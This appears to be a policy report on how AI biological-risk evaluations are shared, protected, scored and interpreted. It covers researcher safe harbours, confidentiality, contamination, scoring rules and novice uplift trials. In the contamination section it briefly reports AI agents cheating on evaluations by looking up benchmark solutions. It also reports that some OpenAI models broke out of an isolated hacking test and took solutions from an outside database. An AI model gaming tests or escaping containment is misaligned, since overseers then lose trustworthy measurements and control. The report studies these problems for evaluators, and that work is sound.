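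Since 2022 the Justice Department has also had a policy of not charging people under the computer fraud law for good-faith security research. A policy is easier to change than a statute, however, and this one covers only tests for a "security flaw or vulnerability". A prompt that defeats a biology filter may count as a security flaw, but a test of whether the model knows dangerous virology probably does not. Ilona Cohen, the chief legal and policy officer of the bug bounty platform HackerOne, told CyberScoop that the department's wording "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*). Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 also made unauthorised access a crime, and Parliament passed it without a defence for researchers.

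### Safe harbours, and who might hide in them

Longpre and colleagues asked developers for two voluntary commitments. Under one, a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue good-faith researchers under computer fraud or copyright law, and would waive any terms that prohibited their research. In return, the researchers would report flaws promptly, avoid harming users, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The 90 days is much shorter than the 12 months the Frontier Model Forum suggests for sharing a serious biological vulnerability more widely.

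The second commitment, a technical safe harbour, would protect researchers' accounts. A trusted outside body, such as a university, could vet researchers in advance, give them traceable access and take responsibility for any misuse. Alternatively, companies could offer an appeals process, ideally with independent reviewers, and restore accounts they had suspended unfairly. Under both commitments, the company would not be the sole judge of who had acted in good faith.

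One objection is that a malicious user could claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on the user's conduct, which a court or reviewer could examine afterwards, and that anyone who broke the law or ignored the disclosure rules would lose it. This is a good answer for the legal safe harbour, because a terrorist gains very little from a company's promise not to sue.

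It is less convincing for the technical one, at least in biology. By the time a reviewer looks at the account, the user may already have the dangerous answer. Bans are also a safeguard, so exempting an account from them weakens the protection. Vetting people in advance seems better for hazardous biology, even though it would exclude some of the little-known researchers the proposal was meant to help.

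Developers have adopted parts of the idea. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research" after seeing an early draft of the paper. Longpre and colleagues' essay on the proposal adds that Cohere, a Canadian developer, allowed deliberate attacks on its system if testers disclosed what they found, but made no explicit legal promise. According to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, none of the seven developers in the original study offered comprehensive protection.

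In January 2026 HackerOne published a standard safe harbour for AI research that any company on its platform can adopt. Participating companies promise not to take legal action against researchers and to support them if someone else does. The safe harbour does not bind third parties, and HackerOne warns researchers against withholding findings until someone pays. CyberScoop noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had generally kept tighter control of their own programmes.

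Anthropic's security policy, for example, still gives the company "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher is acting in good faith, although the company generally presumes good faith if the researcher follows the rules. The policy excludes jailbreaks, which Anthropic asks people to report by email instead. In March 2026 OpenAI opened a public bounty for safety and abuse problems that are not conventional security flaws. Testers now have more places to report a problem than in 2024, but these channels do not guarantee that a company will not act against a tester's account.

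### The comparison with child-safety testing

Developers also need to know whether their models will produce sexual images of children. Testing for this can itself be a crime, because possessing such an image is an offence whatever the tester's motive. In an October 2025 letter to the White House science office, which also covered export licences, OpenAI asked for the Justice Department to grant immunity for this work. It proposed limiting the immunity to "responsible AI companies" that work under strict containment and follow protocols cleared by the department's specialists or a similarly reputable body.

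Britain has started to solve the same problem by statute. In its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), the Home Office accepted that existing law blocked companies from testing for such material or exposed them to serious legal risk. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets a minister create a defence for authorised testers, attach conditions to their authorisation and withdraw it. Testers who breach the conditions could face a fine. The power took effect on 29 June 2026, but testers have no defence under it until the minister makes regulations and authorises them.

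Biology testers have a weaker claim to immunity in the United States than child-safety testers, because the weapons offences already depend on purpose. Under section 58 they are in a position closer to that of child-safety testers, because possession is enough and the tester has to rely on an excuse. The new British defence does not help them, because it applies to a list of obscenity and child-abuse offences that includes neither section 58 nor the biological weapons offences. Ministers can amend the list, but the Home Office justified that power as a way to keep up with changes in the law on prohibited images, and adding a terrorism offence would go well beyond that purpose.

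If either government did write a biological version, the British model would have an advantage over OpenAI's wording, which protects companies. A British minister can authorise anyone, including a non-profit that a developer would not have chosen.

### What a contractor may tell a second client

A consultancy may find a prompt that defeats one developer's biology filter and suspect that it would work on another client's model. If the consultancy has signed an ordinary confidentiality agreement with the first developer, that agreement bars it from warning the second client without the developer's permission. A court might refuse to enforce the agreement if silence would endanger the public, but a small firm would be taking a large risk by relying on that.

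Trade secret law can also restrict sharing, even after a contract ends. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information can qualify as a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it is valuable because others do not know it. A filter's design or an unreleased model's scores would probably qualify. It is less clear whether a weakness that the contractor discovered is the developer's trade secret, since its value to the developer lies mainly in avoiding harm and embarrassment.

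The Act protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A model can be dangerous without anyone having broken the law, so this protection may not cover a tester who warns officials about a dangerous model. California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers who assess serious risks, but only if the developer employs them, which usually excludes an outside consultancy's staff.

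In the United States, copyright requires a human author, so nobody is likely to own the copyright in an answer that a model wrote by itself. Control over transcripts therefore depends on the contract and on trade secret law. Questions written by a specialist can be copyrighted, and an independent contractor normally keeps the copyright unless a written agreement transfers it. The Copyright Act also lets a client own certain kinds of commissioned work from the start if both sides agree in writing, and those kinds include "a test" and "answer material for a test". Congress presumably meant examinations for people, and it is unclear whether a benchmark for an AI model qualifies. Even if the client owns the copyright, it protects only the wording of the questions, so the contractor could write new ones on the same subject unless a duty of confidentiality prevented it.

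The contractor and client can resolve these issues by agreeing on terms before the work starts. The contractor can keep the questions and software it brought to the project, while the client controls the results for its own model. The contract can also allow either side to warn governments and other affected developers in general terms.

A developer can loosen confidentiality terms later, as Anthropic did for Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations a model with strong hacking abilities so that they can secure software. Partners at first had to keep their findings within the programme. Quartz (2026) reported that in May 2026 Anthropic began allowing them to share findings and tools with regulators, industry groups and the public, provided they followed responsible disclosure practice. A similar clause for hazardous biology would have to permit a narrower audience, but it could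 let a contractor warn another developer.

### When rivals exchange warnings

Developers that share information with each other also have to consider competition law. American courts ask whether an exchange of information between competitors is likely to harm competition, rather than treating every exchange as illegal. They are most suspicious when companies share current or future prices, costs, output or business plans.

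The cybersecurity industry faced the same worry. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issued a joint policy statement saying that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They reasoned that such information is usually technical, such as the signature of malicious software, and reveals very little about what a company will charge or produce, and that sharing it can make networks safer.

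By analogy, a jailbreak that defeats several biology filters should be safe to share. A report that an unreleased model has reached a certain level in virology is riskier, because a rival could learn from it how good the model is and perhaps when it will be released. An agreement between companies to delay a release or refuse to supply certain customers would be riskier still, because it restricts what they sell, and American courts do not readily accept a public benefit such as safety as an excuse.

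Applying the 2014 statement to AI is an inference, since the statement concerned cybersecurity. It described how two agencies would use their discretion, so it does not bind a court, a state attorney general, a private plaintiff or the European Commission. In 2015 Congress gave cyber-threat sharing firmer protection, including an explicit antitrust exemption, but set the law to expire after ten years. That law applies to threats to computer systems, so it might cover a jailbreak more readily than a finding about a model's knowledge of biology. In December 2024 the two agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, leaving companies with less to rely on.

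The usual safeguards are to share only technical details, keep them from sales and product staff, and have a lawyer or neutral intermediary review the exchange. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement, which lists permitted uses, follows this approach. For more certainty, companies can describe a planned exchange to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object. A published answer on biological test material would also help developers outside the Forum.

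### Public-records requests

Material that a developer gives to CAISI becomes a federal agency record, which anyone can request under the Freedom of Information Act. The agency must release it unless one of the Act's exemptions applies.

The exemption for confidential commercial information will usually protect what the developer sends. In Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. Filter designs and internal scores should qualify if the developer marks them and obtains that assurance.

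It is less clear whether the exemption covers CAISI's own findings, because it applies to information that the agency obtained from someone else. It would protect parts of a report that reveal the developer's secrets, but not necessarily a list of hazardous questions that government scientists wrote. The Act also has no general exemption for dangerous information. In Milner v. Department of the Navy (2011), the Supreme Court held that the Navy could not use the exemption for an agency's internal personnel rules to withhold maps and data about stored explosives.

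The government has other ways to withhold hazardous findings. It can classify them if they meet the national security criteria, although that would prevent most outside evaluators from reading them. If the company and CAISI have signed a cooperative research and development agreement, a standard contract between federal laboratories and private partners, the law also lets the agency withhold commercially sensitive results for up to five years. That law was written with inventions in mind, so it fits a developer's scores better than a set of questions that are sensitive only because they are dangerous.

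OpenAI wants a broader solution. Lehane asked for an exemption for "sensitive technical data" that companies voluntarily share with CAISI and its partner agencies. The White House could support this, but only Congress can create exemptions. An exemption for prompts, answers and unrepaired weaknesses would protect the public, but one that also covered overall results could hide that a model had failed a test. CAISI had stopped publishing its research by November 2026, so a records request may be one of the few ways left to learn what it found.

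Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 has an exemption that suits hazardous biology better. A public body can withhold information that would be likely to endanger someone's health or safety, if the public interest in withholding it outweighs the interest in disclosure. The UK AI Security Institute could therefore rely on the danger, without having to show that the material was secret for commercial reasons.

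### Findings as evidence in court

If someone used a model to injure people and the victims sued the developer, their lawyers would want to find out what it knew beforehand. In American civil cases, each side can demand documents that are relevant and proportionate to the dispute, which could include a contractor's report, a warning from a competitor and the emails discussing them. Confidentiality agreements do not prevent this, although a judge can restrict who reads the documents. Courts can also order developers to hand over model transcripts. In November 2025, a judge in the copyright litigation between news publishers and OpenAI ordered the company to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations.

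Companies sometimes have their lawyers commission an investigation to protect it from disclosure, but this works poorly for routine testing. In 2020, a federal court ordered Capital One to disclose a security firm's report on a data breach at the bank, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report for business reasons anyway. A developer that tests every model before release would face the same argument. Under the federal rules of evidence, a victim generally cannot use repairs made after an injury to prove negligence, but this rule does not exclude an earlier report that warned of the weakness.

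It is much less clear whether such a report would make a developer liable. A plaintiff could argue that the company knew of a danger and released the model anyway. The company could answer that it tested carefully, fixed what it found and could not have foreseen a criminal's actions. Both arguments draw on established negligence law, but we can only guess how courts would apply them to a biological attack involving an AI model. A company that ignores a rival's warning is worse off in court than one that never heard of the problem, which gives companies a reason to avoid receiving such warnings.

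In its letter, OpenAI suggests rewarding companies that work with CAISI by exempting them from state laws on the safety and security of frontier models. That might encourage more testing, but it would also remove duties such as California's publication requirement. A 2005 US law on medical errors offers a more limited model. It lets hospitals report errors to approved safety organisations, and plaintiffs generally cannot obtain those reports or use them in court, though they can still get the patient's original medical records. A similar law for AI could protect the warnings that developers exchange but still let courts obtain the underlying test results, so that a company could not keep a bad score out of court by sharing it.

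## What goes wrong in practice when test material moves?

Suppose a virologist writes 200 questions about failed laboratory experiments and sends them, with the answers, to a contractor. The contractor asks ten other specialists to check them, then works with a developer to run them on an unreleased model. Two months later, a government institute repeats the test. Plenty can still go wrong even though everyone has the necessary contracts and licences.

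At the first handover, one of the ten specialists pastes a question into a public chatbot out of curiosity, which gives the chatbot's owner a copy. The others leave the questions in their email long after they finish. At the second handover, the developer's servers record every question as the test runs. The contractor then finds six wrong answers and corrects only its own copy. At the third handover, the developer passes the uncorrected answers to the institute. The institute marks the model's replies with different software and gets a score eight points lower than the contractor's, and nobody can tell whether the model or the test has changed.

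### How questions get into training data

Developers train their models largely on text from the web, so a test question posted online can easily end up in the training data. Private questions can get there through ordinary use. *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025) notes that OpenAI added conversations from its chat website to its training data, but not requests sent through its API. The team therefore ran most of its tests through the API and never typed an expert's solution into ChatGPT, precautions that the specialist in the example did not take.

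Suppose a model would score 40% on a test it had never seen, but has memorised the answers to 20% of the questions. It gets the memorised fifth right and 40% of the rest, so it scores 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 40% = 52%. That 12-point gain is larger than the gap of about nine points between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT).

More generally, if *p* is the model's true score and *m* is the share of questions it has memorised, contamination adds *m*(1 − *p*) to its score, assuming the memorised questions are no easier than the others. A model with a true score of 80% would gain only four points from the same leak. Contamination therefore raises weak models' scores most and makes the differences between models look smaller than they are.

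Training on a test's prompts makes a model look more dangerous than it is when the test measures dangerous knowledge. This may lead to unnecessary restrictions, but it is the safer mistake. On a safeguard test, the same training makes the model look safer than it is. For example, a model that would otherwise refuse 40% of hazardous requests may refuse 52% of the test's prompts if it has trained on 20% of them.

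*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) describes five ways a model can get at an answer, and argues that keeping the test set private prevents only the first, a leak of the questions themselves. The model may also have read the paper a question was based on, or a later report that settles a question about the future. It may have seen enough questions of the same type to recognise the pattern. Lastly, an agent may find the answer while the test is running.

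The second route matters less for biological misuse than for most subjects, because a model that learned virology from published papers can still pass that knowledge on to an attacker. Angulo and colleagues accept that earlier exposure is a problem only if it lets the model score well without the ability the test is meant to measure. Tests in which a model predicts experimental results are more vulnerable. OpenAI's Bio-Probe relies on 21 unpublished experiments and will lose its value as academics publish them.

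The fifth route applies only to models that can use tools. Hamin and Edelman, who work on evaluations at CAISI, searched the centre's old test records for cheating. They found that models had succeeded by looking up solutions in at least 0.3% of the records for one hacking benchmark and 0.1% for one coding benchmark. Those rates are too low to change a score much, but they are minimums and date from 2025. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that its models had broken out of an isolated hacking test and taken solutions from an outside company's database, although later accounts disagree about whether the models reached an answer key. Anyone who tests a capable agent now has to consider where the answers are stored as well as whether the agent has internet access.

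### Markers, held-back questions and tests run by the owner

A marker string, also called a canary, is a long, unique code that the author puts in every file of a dataset. Developers can search their training data for the code and remove any document that contains it. If a model can recite the code, its training data must have included it. SecureBio adds such strings to its tests and checks whether any tasks have leaked onto the public internet.

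Markers work only if developers look for them. According to the online essay *reasons to care about canary strings*, both Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 could reproduce these markers. Google had chosen to filter out the text of benchmark questions rather than look for markers. That method can catch a question copied without its marker, as the curious specialist did. But Google can search only for questions it has, and the owner of a private dataset may not want to share them.

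A recited marker is also weak evidence of a leak, because articles about a benchmark may contain it too. *AgentFairBench* (2026) describes a benchmark with the same marker in its public files and on every private question. If a model recites the marker and its developer never had the public files, the private questions have probably leaked. But it would be hard to show that a developer's web crawler had never collected the public files. For hazardous biology, it would be better to put a different, unpublished code in each recipient's copy, which would also show whose copy had leaked.

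Another remedy is to keep some questions private and compare the model's scores on the public and private sets. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a study of medical advice, tested whether this works. The researchers released 30% of their cases and kept 70% private. They then deliberately contaminated one system by putting the public cases and their answers in its instructions, and another by training it on them. Both did almost perfectly on the public cases and clearly worse on the private ones.

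Real contamination is usually milder and harder to detect. Suppose an author shares 250 questions and holds back 50, and a model scores 52% on the first group and 40% on the second. With so few questions held back, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 15 points in either direction, so the author could not be confident of a leak. Holding back more questions would make a leak easier to detect but leave fewer to share. The author could also check whether other models show the same gap, since the held-back questions might be harder.

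Held-back questions can also lose their secrecy when they are used. A frontier model normally runs on its developer's servers, so an evaluator who puts a question to the model also sends it to the developer.

A test's owner can limit the damage by running the test for the developer. SecureBio does this with its private tests and does not give developers the answers or scoring guides. Its terms forbid developers to train on any part of a test, and it can refuse to run one if the protections seem inadequate. Running the test this way protects the answers better than the questions, which still pass through the developer's servers and may be kept there unless the company agrees not to keep them. A developer willing to break the terms could have its own biologists answer the questions and train its model on the results.

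The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, is trying an arrangement that reverses the roles. Its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs* explain that developers submit their models and NIST runs them on data the developers have not seen. Testing was due to begin in summer 2026 with three subjects, including genomics but not biological misuse. The developer of a frontier model would have to trust the tester with the model itself, one of its most valuable secrets, so most would probably agree only with a government body, if at all.

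### Copies, accounts and people

Each test creates new copies of the material. SecureBio ran its agent tests of GPT-5.5 with Inspect, free software from UK AISI that logs each run. A log normally includes the questions, the correct answers and the model's full replies, so a colleague who opens one to check a single score also gets the dataset and any hazardous output. If the team saves its logs in a shared folder, everyone with access can read them.

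The company that runs the model may also keep a record of the prompts and responses. Developers have commonly stored these for about a month to look for abuse, and longer if their monitoring flagged them. Prompts about dangerous biology are more likely than most to be flagged, so the company may keep the most sensitive test material longest and have a human reviewer look at it. Some customers can arrange for the company to keep nothing.

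A court order can override even a firm promise to delete data. In May 2025, a judge in the copyright litigation against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, and the order applied until late September. An evaluator whose contract promised deletion within 30 days could not have prevented the company from keeping the data longer.

The most detailed official guidance on custody comes from computer security. NIST's Special Publication 800-171 covers "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive government information that contractors and universities hold. It tells them to:

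- give people only the access they need for their work
- encrypt the information in storage and in transit
- keep records of who uses the system and what they do
- screen people before giving them access, and close their accounts when they leave
- wipe storage devices before reusing or discarding them.

NIST protects the models and data in its own testing programme as controlled unclassified information. A private evaluator with no government contract does not have to follow the guidance for such information but could use it as a checklist. In the example, the rule on closing accounts would have dealt with the ten specialists' leftover copies only if the contractor had kept the questions on its own system and never emailed them.

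Each of these measures has limits. Encryption protects the data on a stolen laptop, but not from someone who has the password. Access lists go out of date as people change jobs. Vetting can uncover a false identity or a criminal record, but it cannot predict what a person will do later. UK AISI has advertised posts that require basic government vetting and sometimes a higher clearance. A small consultancy that needs a virologist for two days cannot easily do the same, and clearance could take longer than the whole test. It may be more practical to show each outside specialist only the questions in their field.

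Nobody can recheck a disputed score once the transcripts are deleted, so an evaluator could keep one encrypted copy of the material for a fixed period and delete the rest. After that, it could keep only the scores, the settings and a digital fingerprint of the dataset. The fingerprint is a short code that is computed from the file and changes if anyone alters a single character. It reveals none of the questions, but comparing fingerprints would have shown at once that the contractor and the institute were using different answer keys.

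### Why two scores on the same dataset may not be comparable

Even a perfectly secure dataset can produce conflicting scores. The table shows how a model that can answer 40% of a test's questions without guessing would score under different rules.

| Format and scoring rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Written answers, no guessing | 40% |
| One correct option out of five, and the model guesses when it does not know | 52% |
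| Five statements, the model must select every correct one and no others, and it guesses when it does not know | 42% |
| Written answers, and the model refuses a tenth of the questions, which count as wrong | 36% |
| The same written answers, leaving out the refused questions | 40% |

Guessing on an ordinary multiple-choice test adds as many points here as memorising a fifth of the questions. Developers sometimes use different formats within a single report. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives results for the VCT in its select-all format and for an 82-question test of laboratory protocols in multiple-choice format. The two percentages are on different scales, so the higher score on the protocol test does not show that the model is better at protocols.

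SecureBio's report on GPT-5.5 shows that a model's ranking can depend on how refusals are scored. GPT-5.5 scored 53.2% on World-Class Biology, the second-highest result of any leading model SecureBio had tested. When SecureBio left out refused questions, using the same dataset and the same model answers, three earlier OpenAI models scored higher than GPT-5.5. One of them, GPT-5.4, scored 57.2% on the questions it answered but refused about 16% of the test, so its score would fall to about 48% if refusals counted as wrong.

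Subsets cause similar confusion. The full VCT has 322 questions and includes images. It also has a text-only subset, and SecureBio charts models' scores on the two separately. Anyone who compared one model's score on the full set with another's on the subset would be comparing results from two different tests with the same name.

The tools available to the model also matter. CAISI had been running a well-known coding benchmark with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. The benchmark's instructions did not make clear whether to allow access, and CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* explains that staff noticed the difference only because the other evaluators had published their transcripts. Evaluators seldom publish transcripts for hazardous biology, so a similar mismatch there could go unnoticed for much longer.

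Government testers have begun to agree on some rules. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes bodies from nine countries and the European Union, published guidance for outside evaluators. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends always using the same scoring criteria and graders when comparing models, and checking automated marking against human judgement on a sample of answers. It is more flexible about prompts, because a prompt that suits one model may bring out much less of what another can do. That is sensible, but two evaluators can follow the guidance and still get different scores.

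Evaluators can also assume different attackers in their misuse tests. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that they often don't state this assumption, and proposes describing the attacker by six attributes, such as technical skill, money and time. A score that would be alarming if the attacker is a novice with a week to work may mean very little if it is a state laboratory.

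Few reports give enough detail to sort out such differences. In the audit by Angulo and colleagues, only 13% of documents reported how much effort the evaluators had put into getting the model's best performance, and none addressed all five routes of contamination. The two people who coded the documents often disagreed, so the exact figures are uncertain. Readers can avoid many of these problems when comparing biology scores by using a single source, such as SecureBio's public dashboard, which covers models from nine companies.

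### When people hold material too tightly

Most of these problems are reasons to share less, but secrecy also creates problems, the first of which is duplicated work. The VCT's 322 questions took 57 virologists to produce. If each developer and institute commissions a private test on the same subject, they will compete for the same few specialists.

Secrecy also hides mistakes in answer keys. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse checked the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions, and estimated that published evidence contradicted about 29% of the answers. It could check them because the questions were public. A private test may have a better answer key, but outsiders cannot verify that. Such errors matter for safety because they lower the scores of the best models most. If 10% of the answers in a key are wrong, a model that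 answers every question correctly will score about 90%, and a dangerous model will look slightly less capable than it is.

Small evaluators suffer most. The International Network advises them to inspect a test's questions by hand where possible, and to consider whether others have reported results on the same test. They can do neither with a private dataset they have never seen. Some owners share their datasets on request. *Deterministic access to global viral sequence data enables robust agentic scientific discovery* (2026) provides the code for its virology benchmark but withholds the full dataset to prevent contamination, and directs interested researchers to contact the authors. This arrangement takes almost no effort to run and is faster than formal managed access, but it is less fair because it depends on the authors replying and lets them decide who may check their work.

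A dataset's owner can often publish part of the material. *BioDisclose* (2026), which tests whether models reveal hazardous biomedical details, sets out a plan to publish its scoring guide, analysis code, overall results and cleaned-up descriptions of its 24 scenarios, with placeholders for the dangerous details. Outsiders can then check the method and the statistics, but not whether the expert who marked an answer as dangerous was right. Somebody with access to the full material has to check that.

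Deciding early what to release also helps. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), from the research organisation RAND, recommends that researchers assess the hazard of their likely findings before a project starts, again within its first eight weeks, and at the end. Independent reviewers would examine the worrying cases, while most projects would pass quickly. Test developers could use the first assessment to separate hazardous questions from harmless ones before anyone has copied them.

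People restrict test material for two reasons that call for different treatment. A harmless question about cell culture needs protection from contamination only while evaluators are still using it. Once a new version of the test replaces it, the owner can publish the question and its answer so outsiders can check the old scores for mistakes. A question whose answer would help someone make a weapon has to stay restricted even after the test is retired, and so do the logs that contain it.

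## How much can outsiders conclude from results they cannot fully inspect?

A system card usually gives scores, a comparison with experts and a verdict, but leaves out most of the questions, the transcripts and the full threat model. Anyone who judges real-world risk from the scores has to assume that the questions measure a skill an attacker needs, that the model can pass that skill on to someone with little training, and that this person can then use it in a laboratory.

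Secrecy accounts for only part of the uncertainty. If developers published every question, outsiders could check whether a test measures the right skill, but they still could not tell whether the model would help a novice, because that takes an experiment with people.

### Epoch AI's review of eight developers

In June 2025, the research group Epoch AI examined what eight developers had published about their biological tests. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, found that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Anthropic reported ten tests for Claude Opus 4, while OpenAI reported four for o3 and o4-mini. Meta's testing was less comprehensive. Ho and Berg found no statement from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek about whether they had run any tests.

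Outsiders could interpret the public benchmarks most easily, because they could usually see example questions. But most of these benchmarks had saturated, meaning the best models scored so near the top that their scores barely distinguished them. Models mostly scored below the experts in early 2023 and clearly above them two years later. Of the three benchmarks developers used most, only the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) still left much room for higher scores.

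Ho and Berg also considered the VCT the most relevant of the three benchmarks to misuse. In one part of LAB-Bench, a broader benchmark, the model must find an error that the designers inserted into a published protocol, but an attacker could look up the correct version. Many questions in the third benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, resembled science quiz questions.

They concluded that a low score on these benchmarks is a good sign that a model adds little risk, while a high score is ambiguous. The benchmarks therefore lost their most useful function once every leading model did well on them, because high scores neither rule out danger nor show how large it is.

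Readers knew much less about the other tests. In one Anthropic trial, participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon, and those with only the internet scored 25%. Anthropic set its threshold for significant additional risk at five times that baseline, or 125%. This makes sense if scores can exceed 100%, but the system card did not give the range. Ho and Berg doubted that concern about hazards explained all the omissions, since the range of a scale would not help an attacker. They also pointed out that developers have an incentive to test or report too little, because finding a danger means extra work and restrictions.

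Even so, Ho and Berg thought Anthropic's stricter precautions were "largely justified". Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out the danger, and the published tests could not rule it out either. The same weak evidence would not have justified a developer in declaring its model safe. Sceptics argued that making a weapon takes hands-on skill and a well-equipped laboratory, which the tests hardly covered. Ho and Berg took both objections seriously, but noted that many people already have access to laboratories and that virologists did not treat hands-on skill as the main obstacle.

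### What later reports changed

One of the four silent developers, xAI, published biology scores for Grok 4 two months later. By late 2026, OpenAI was also reporting harder tests, such as predicting the results of unpublished experiments, and SecureBio was publishing its own accounts of some models. Readers can now sometimes compare a developer's account with an outside evaluator's, though the questions and threat models mostly remain private.

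Benchmarks have continued to saturate. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), used item response theory, a statistical method also used for school exams, to estimate how difficult each question is and how well it separates stronger from weaker models. The study found that many benchmark tasks no longer gave any information about the leading models, and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real-world risk.

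An average score can hide progress on the questions that not all models can answer. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions and every recent model answers the same 80 correctly. If a new model gets ten of the other 20 right and its predecessor got five, the overall score rises only from 85% to 90%, even though the new model answered twice as many of those 20 correctly. Readers would need results for each question to see this, and system cards rarely include them.

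Stronger claims about capability have not led to high risk ratings. Anthropic concluded in the system card for *Claude Mythos Preview* that the model had probably crossed the company's threshold for help with known weapons, according to *CB Threat Models*, an online summary. Anthropic still rated the catastrophic risk "very low but not negligible", citing its filters and other safeguards.

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover any model that could "significantly help" threat actors. It now requires a model to replace scarce experts. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said in August 2026 that its models might give relevant threat actors significant uplift but did not meet the new threshold. Outsiders can compare the two definitions, but they would need the full results to tell whether a model now below the threshold would have crossed the old one.

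### What happened when novices tried the work

Uplift trials examine the assumptions that benchmarks leave untested. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports Active Site's trial, the largest randomised trial of novices in a physical laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of novices on computer tasks. In all three studies, the comparison group had internet access but no AI model.

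| Study | Participants | Models | Result with a model | Result without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 laboratory employees with no experience of this kind of work | OpenAI's o1 | 3 of 5 succeeded at the first attempt | 1 of 5 |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices, mostly undergraduates | Leading models of mid-2025 | 4 of 77 completed the core tasks (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
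| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Leading models of early to mid-2025 | 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) | Baseline |

At Los Alamos, participants had about three days to get bacteria to take up a piece of DNA and produce a harmless protein. The group using the model did better, but with five people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap at least that big in its favour about a quarter of the time. One more person in each group succeeded at the second attempt. The paper gives the comparison group's final total as three, although its own counts add up to two. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which makes the result harder to interpret.

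Romero-Severson and colleagues called the study a pilot and argued that trials like it should focus on how people use a model and where they fail, not on statistical significance. In preparatory work, for example, volunteers repeatedly got instructions from an earlier version of ChatGPT to press a red button that their equipment did not have. The researchers did not see that problem with o1, but participants complained that its long answers slowed them down.

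Active Site's participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but nobody taught them the techniques. The five tasks modelled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. To succeed on the main measure, a participant had to complete three of them: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. The group with AI could use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without safety filters.

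So few people completed all three tasks that the main result is very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the models' effect runs from cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to raising it more than two and a half times. Active Site had planned for success rates of roughly 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates it observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

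Other measures suggest some benefit. With AI, 68.8% of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues combined the data from all tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one.

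### Why high scores and small laboratory gains can both be true

Zhang and colleagues found much more uplift than Hong and colleagues, and the main difference between the studies was the work participants did. Zhang's novices answered questions and wrote code at a computer, while Hong's had to keep cells alive. Newer models do not explain the gap, because participants in both studies could use o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

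The expert who writes a benchmark question has also done part of the model's work by identifying the problem, choosing the relevant details and describing them in technical language. A novice with a failed experiment may not know which details matter, or whether the model's answer is wrong. Even on computer-based tasks, the models working alone often outscored the novices who used them. Zhang and colleagues inferred that people were not using the models to their full ability.

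The same thing may have happened in the laboratory. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can show a problem that a beginner cannot describe. Participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because some techniques are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

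In the DNA assembly task, the models also often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI submitted their first orders sooner than those without it, but were about as likely to ask for the right things. A better model could fix this even if the user's skills stayed the same, so the trial is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. It is better evidence about beginners' trouble with physical technique, which a new model is less likely to fix.

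Treating practical skill as a dependable barrier would still be a mistake. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argued that safety assessments based on this assumption could create a false sense of security. They pointed to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. His case shows that a determined amateur can succeed, but it doesn't show how often this happens, and it involved chemistry rather than virology. Active Site's results, however, partly support their argument. More than half the participants without AI learned to grow cells, a task that researchers had expected to depend on training from a mentor.

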